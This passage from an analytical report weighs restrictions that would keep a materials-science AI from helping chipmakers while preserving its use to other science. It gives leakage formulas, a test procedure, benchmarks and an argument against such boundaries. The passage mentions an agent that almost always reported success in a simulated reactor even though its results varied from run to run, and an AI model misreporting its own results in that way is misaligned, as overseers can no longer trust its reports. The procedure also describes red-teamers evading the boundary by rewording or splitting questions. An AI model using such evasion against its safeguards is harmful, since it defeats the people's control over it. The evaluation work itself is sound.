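A developer could require users to delay publishing their results as a condition of access. If approved users waited two years, the insulator in the earlier example would arrive in 2035 instead of 2033. A solar coating that takes three years to reach the market would take five. A delay on every paper would therefore set back the fields the boundary is meant to protect as much as it set back chipmaking. The delay would also fail whenever someone without access to the AI published the same result first.

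Review before publication can be more selective. The Corson panel's 60 days for comments would give a specialist enough time to read a paper and ask for changes. This works well if the part useful to chipmakers is incidental to the paper. For example, a paper on catalysts might include a recipe for coating the inside of very narrow holes, and catalyst researchers might not miss the recipe if it were removed. But other solar researchers need the solar film's recipe to repeat the experiment, so review works badly in that case.

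Many universities would refuse either condition. Their researchers need to publish to get jobs and grants, and students have to submit theses. US universities could also lose their exemption from export controls for open research if they accepted limits on publication.

Reviewers could reduce the burden by delaying only the results that a chipmaker could use while the boundary is in force. If the boundary lasts three years, they would delay papers on heat spreaders and resists but not on gate insulators. If it is meant to last decades, a two-year delay makes little difference to any of these papers.

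## Testing and scoring a proposed boundary

Every boundary described so far lets some help reach chipmakers and blocks some other science, so comparing two boundaries requires measuring both effects. A designer can choose a set of sample tasks and measure people's success rates without the materials AI (N), with an unrestricted version (U), and with the boundary in place (R).

Leakage, the share of the AI's benefit to chipmaking that survives the boundary, comes from the chip tasks:

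leakage = (R − N) / (U − N)

Scientific cost is the share of the AI's benefit to other science that the boundary destroys. It comes from the other tasks:

scientific cost = 1 − (R − N) / (U − N)

The success rates in this example are invented:

| Tasks | Without the AI (N) | Unrestricted AI (U) | Restricted AI (R) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 20% | 60% | 50% | Leakage: 30/40 = 75% |
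| Other science | 20% | 60% | 56% | Scientific cost: 1 − 36/40 = 10% |

This boundary removes a quarter of the help to chipmakers and a tenth of the help to everyone else. Refusing a random quarter of all questions would give the same leakage, 75%, but would also remove a quarter of the help to everyone else. With random refusals, the leakage and the share of other help removed always add up to about 100%. In the example they add up to 85%, so the boundary is only slightly better than chance at telling chip work from other work.

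### The test procedure

1. Decide who will use the AI and how long the boundary has to last.
2. Ask chip engineers for tasks from every stage, from choosing a material to raising the yield. Include some that never mention chips, such as a request for an oxide with a high dielectric constant.
3. Collect tasks from each retained field, with extra ones from work close to chips, such as silicon solar cells. Score each field separately, because an average can hide a severe loss in one of them.
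4. Keep the tasks secret from the people who design the boundary, who could otherwise fit it to the test.
5. Divide the participants at random into three groups, one for each version of the test. Give all three the same time and the same other tools.
6. Encourage the chip engineers with the restricted AI to get round the boundary, for instance by rewording a question or splitting it into parts.
7. Ask experts to grade the results without knowing which group produced them, then calculate both scores and their margins of error.

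The margins of error can be wide. With 100 independent attempts in each group, the 75% leakage in the example would have a 95% range of roughly 44% to 106%. With 1,000 attempts, it would be about 65% to 85%. Agents also vary from run to run. Yanguas-Gil describes an agent that adjusted the gas doses in a simulated ALD reactor. Ten runs from the same starting point gave noticeably different doses, although the agent almost always reported success.

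*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% finished the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those without. If a restricted model had led to a rate of 6.0%, the leakage formula would have given 43%, but this figure would be meaningless because the unrestricted models had no measurable benefit on this outcome.

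Partial credit makes this problem less likely. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the novices with language models were ahead on 21 of them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit on work done at a computer, where novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with the novices, so a test designer should also test the AI by itself. The participants in a test on chips should be engineers, since novices are unlikely to improve a processor.

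Counting tasks can also misstate leakage when a few results are worth much more than the rest. Suppose an unrestricted AI solves ten chip tasks that nobody could solve without it, and the restricted version solves only one of them. By task count, the leakage is 10%. But if that one task produces a gate insulator worth as much as the other nine results together, half of the benefit has leaked. Chip engineers should therefore estimate each task's value before the test begins.

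### When chipmakers already have a strong general model

The example assumes that chipmakers have no AI of their own, but they can rent strong general models. In *Micius-Flash*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several models on semiconductor knowledge and on multi-step semiconductor work with software tools. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88% on the first and 87% on the second. Micius-Flash, a much smaller model they had trained specially for semiconductor engineering, scored 50% and 62%. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

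The fair comparison therefore gives all three groups the general model. The table shows how this could change the invented result for chip tasks. The last column is U − R, the success that the boundary prevents.

| What chipmakers already have | N | U | R | Leakage | Success prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 20% | 60% | 50% | 75% | 10 points |
| A general model that fails every task the boundary blocks | 45% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 10 points |
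| A general model that solves half of the blocked tasks | 45% | 60% | 55% | 67% | 5 points |
| A general model that solves everything the materials AI can | 60% | 60% | 60% | Undefined | 0 points |

In the second row, the boundary blocks exactly the same tasks as before, and leakage falls from 75% to 33% only because the materials AI has less to add. In the last row, the boundary achieves nothing, which no percentage can show. A designer should therefore report the success prevented alongside the leakage.

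The new comparison can make the scientific loss look larger. If the general model raises N to 45% on the other tasks and the other two rates stay the same, the loss rises from 10% to 27%, even though the boundary still lowers the success rate by only 4 percentage points.

In work on AI risk, "marginal risk" means the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are easy to get elsewhere, but most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing a new model with existing models as well as with the web, but warns that relying on existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. *Open Problems in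 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, and that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk.

The same could happen with chips. If ten materials AIs each raised success on chip tasks by 4 points over the last, every developer could say its own contribution was small, even though together they would add 40 points. A designer can guard against this by scoring each AI twice, once against the tools available today and once against those available on a fixed past date.

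### Where the tasks could come from

Existing tests cover parts of the chip side. *CHIPS-FF* (Wines and Choudhary, 2024) evaluates interatomic potentials on 104 materials typical of semiconductor components. Its tests include the energy needed to remove an atom, the energy of surfaces, how strongly two materials stick together, and the structure of disordered silicon. The 16 potentials it evaluated are now old, but the tasks are still useful. Their main gap is that the tests on missing atoms cover only neutral defects, while charged defects also affect transistors.

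The formulas use success rates, so an average error also has to be converted into one. One way is to count a calculation as a success if it leads the engineer to choose the same material as a DFT calculation would.

For ALD, Yanguas-Gil describes 70 questions with answers graded by seven experts, 30 challenges in which a model must identify which gases will grow a film, and the simulated reactor. These tasks don't clearly belong on either side of the boundary, because solar factories also use ALD. A designer could put tasks about coating very deep, narrow holes on the chip list and tasks about ordinary flat films on the other list. Yanguas-Gil says there are still "huge gaps" in our knowledge of how well language models handle materials synthesis.

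Tests of manufacturing mostly measure knowledge. *FAB-Bench* (Qian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions and answers built from conference papers, patents and industry standards. It tests how well a model answers from documents, which is quite different from running a process. For device simulation, *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) says that researchers still need to coordinate to build a semiconductor database.

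*ChipBench* (2026) tests circuit design, which most materials AIs don't do. Tasks on which the AI makes no difference add noise without changing the leakage, so ChipBench is suitable only for testing a general agent that can also design circuits. The best system passed 37% of ChipBench's tasks after passing 95% on an older benchmark, which shows the danger of relying on easy tests.

The closest thing to a trial of factory work comes from Lam Research, a chip equipment maker. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had engineers and algorithms compete in a simulator to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. When that engineer began the work and an algorithm finished it,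 the best combination had a median cost of $52,000.

This design shows how to calculate leakage when everyone succeeds eventually. The benefit is the money saved, here $53,000. If a restricted algorithm had cut the cost only to $80,000, it would have saved $25,000, and the leakage would be 47%. However, the simulator is proprietary and covers a single step. None of these tests measures whether an AI can make hundreds of steps work together in a real factory.

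Test tasks for the other side of the boundary are easier to find. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) turns 15 recent studies in computational materials science into 94 tasks. The researchers ran the compute-heavy simulations in advance, so an agent only has to prepare the input files or analyse the results, and a program grades the answers. Agents built on nine language models passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the tasks.

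A score of 97.9% leaves little room to measure an improvement, and a damaged model might still pass nearly every task. The designer should therefore use the versions in which the agent carries out a longer chain of steps with less guidance, because the strongest agents did worse only on those. The designer also needs to sort the tasks, because one of the 15 studies is about boron arsenide, the heat-spreader material. CompMat-Bench contains no laboratory work, so the designer would have to add experiments from each retained field.

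### Three systems compared

No one has run the full procedure on a materials AI. The estimates below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| System and boundary | Leakage | Scientific cost | Success prevented on chip tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery-electrolyte predictor with a fixed form | Very low | Low for electrolytes, almost total for other fields | Depends on what a broader version could do |
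| Universal interatomic potential with some data or structures excluded | High | Moderate to high | Very little, because similar potentials are public |
| General science agent with an output filter | High for new materials, lower for manufacturing | Low or high, depending on the filter | Little, unless chipmakers lack the agent's tools |

An AI battery-electrolyte predictor that accepts only a form about lithium and sodium electrolytes would hardly help with any chip task. The share of scientific help lost to this restriction depends almost entirely on which other tasks are tested. If they are all about electrolytes, the loss is close to zero. If they include solar cells and catalysts, and an unrestricted version could have helped with those, the loss is close to 100%. If the developer never planned a broader version, there is nothing to restrict, and the leakage is undefined because U and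 N are equal.

**The universal interatomic potential.** Excluding elements or datasets does limited good, because potentials transfer so much between materials. The potential that Zhou and colleagues copied for their heat-flow simulations was trained on general inorganic crystals and not tuned for chip materials. Its copies also worked for copper bonded to diamond, another combination that conducts heat well. The strength they predicted differed by 2.8% from that predicted by potentials trained directly on DFT.

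Zhou and colleagues could choose from 22 families of released models, so if one developer restricted its potential, a chip engineer could use another. A potential probably makes little difference to manufacturing tasks such as raising yield, with or without a boundary.

In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) built a general science agent by connecting Claude Opus 5.5 to a database of about 15 million DFT calculations, several models trained on that data, and a table of reactions between 193,416 stable compounds. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar absorber that nobody had tried in a cell. In just over four minutes, it chose Sr₂ZnP₂ and wrote a plan for making it, including a warning that bare silica and alumina crucibles would react with the product.

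Pires and colleagues then took away some of the agent's tools. Without the reaction table, the agent found another candidate but could not give a reliable way to make it. With web search alone, it proposed a compound already discussed in the literature. Each answer came from a single run, so these examples don't establish success rates.

The same tools would help a chip engineer. The database includes dielectric calculations on about 360,000 entries, so an agent could search it for gate insulators. The agent could also check the reaction table used to rule out the crucibles for signs that an oxide would react with silicon, as researchers asked about hafnium oxide in 1996. Blocking such questions would also block many ordinary questions about crucibles, since silicon and silica are common laboratory materials.

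Because the tools made so much difference, a developer might restrict them but not the language model. This would probably not delay a large chipmaker for long, since the database is public and the reaction table took 15,533 core-hours to compute, or about a week on one 96-core server. In a fair test, the chip engineers in all three groups would have the public database as well as a general model.

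### The case that no boundary can work

The difficulties with these systems suggest a more general argument:

1. Chips and other products depend on the same science, so an AI that is good at one is good at the other.
2. A result looks the same whatever someone intends to do with it.
3. A filter therefore has to trust the purpose that users state, which lets chip work through, or judge the content of each answer, which blocks other science too.

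If all three claims hold, no boundary can have low leakage and also block little other science. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the topic filter released most of the answers useful to chipmakers, while the usefulness filter blocked 30% of the answers on other subjects.

Late-stage work is easier to separate because chips and solar cells share the physics of defects but not factory data. Kanarik and colleagues say that each experiment on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes for a process. In a competition they ran, algorithms that started without an engineer's data beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. Data from batteries or catalysts would probably not have made up for the missing engineer's data.

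According to *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), language models can draft manufacturing plans fluently, but the plans include steps that the available equipment cannot carry out or that break limits on heat and contamination. The paper proposes connecting the model to a program that checks each plan against the factory's rules. A developer could decline to make that connection with very little loss to other fields.

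This answers the first claim well for manufacturing, but not for the early search for materials. A boundary at the late stage could therefore have low leakage on manufacturing tasks and still release the most important result.

**An allow-list makes the user's purpose irrelevant.** The second claim is a problem only if the AI can produce results chipmakers want, and an AI limited to battery electrolytes can hardly do that.

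The allow-list avoids the dilemma by excluding most of the science from the start. Adding subjects such as silicon solar cells would bring the dilemma back. The argument therefore fails against a narrow AI but remains strong against a general one.

**Slowing a contribution may be enough.** The third claim shows that a filter will make mistakes of one kind or the other, but not that the mistakes must be too large to accept. For example, the gate insulator would reach the market in 2037 without AI and in 2033 if AI replaced the first stage of development. If a boundary with 75% leakage also let through 75% of the time saved, the insulator would arrive in 2034 instead of 2033. That one-year delay could be worth having for someone who wants time to prepare for stronger AI.

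This seems the best of the three objections for a general materials AI, but it depends on what else chipmakers can use. If a public potential or a rented model offers the same help, the delay lasts only until an engineer switches to it, which might take a few weeks. A year's delay would probably require most leading developers to adopt similar boundaries and chipmakers not to train a good enough model of their own.
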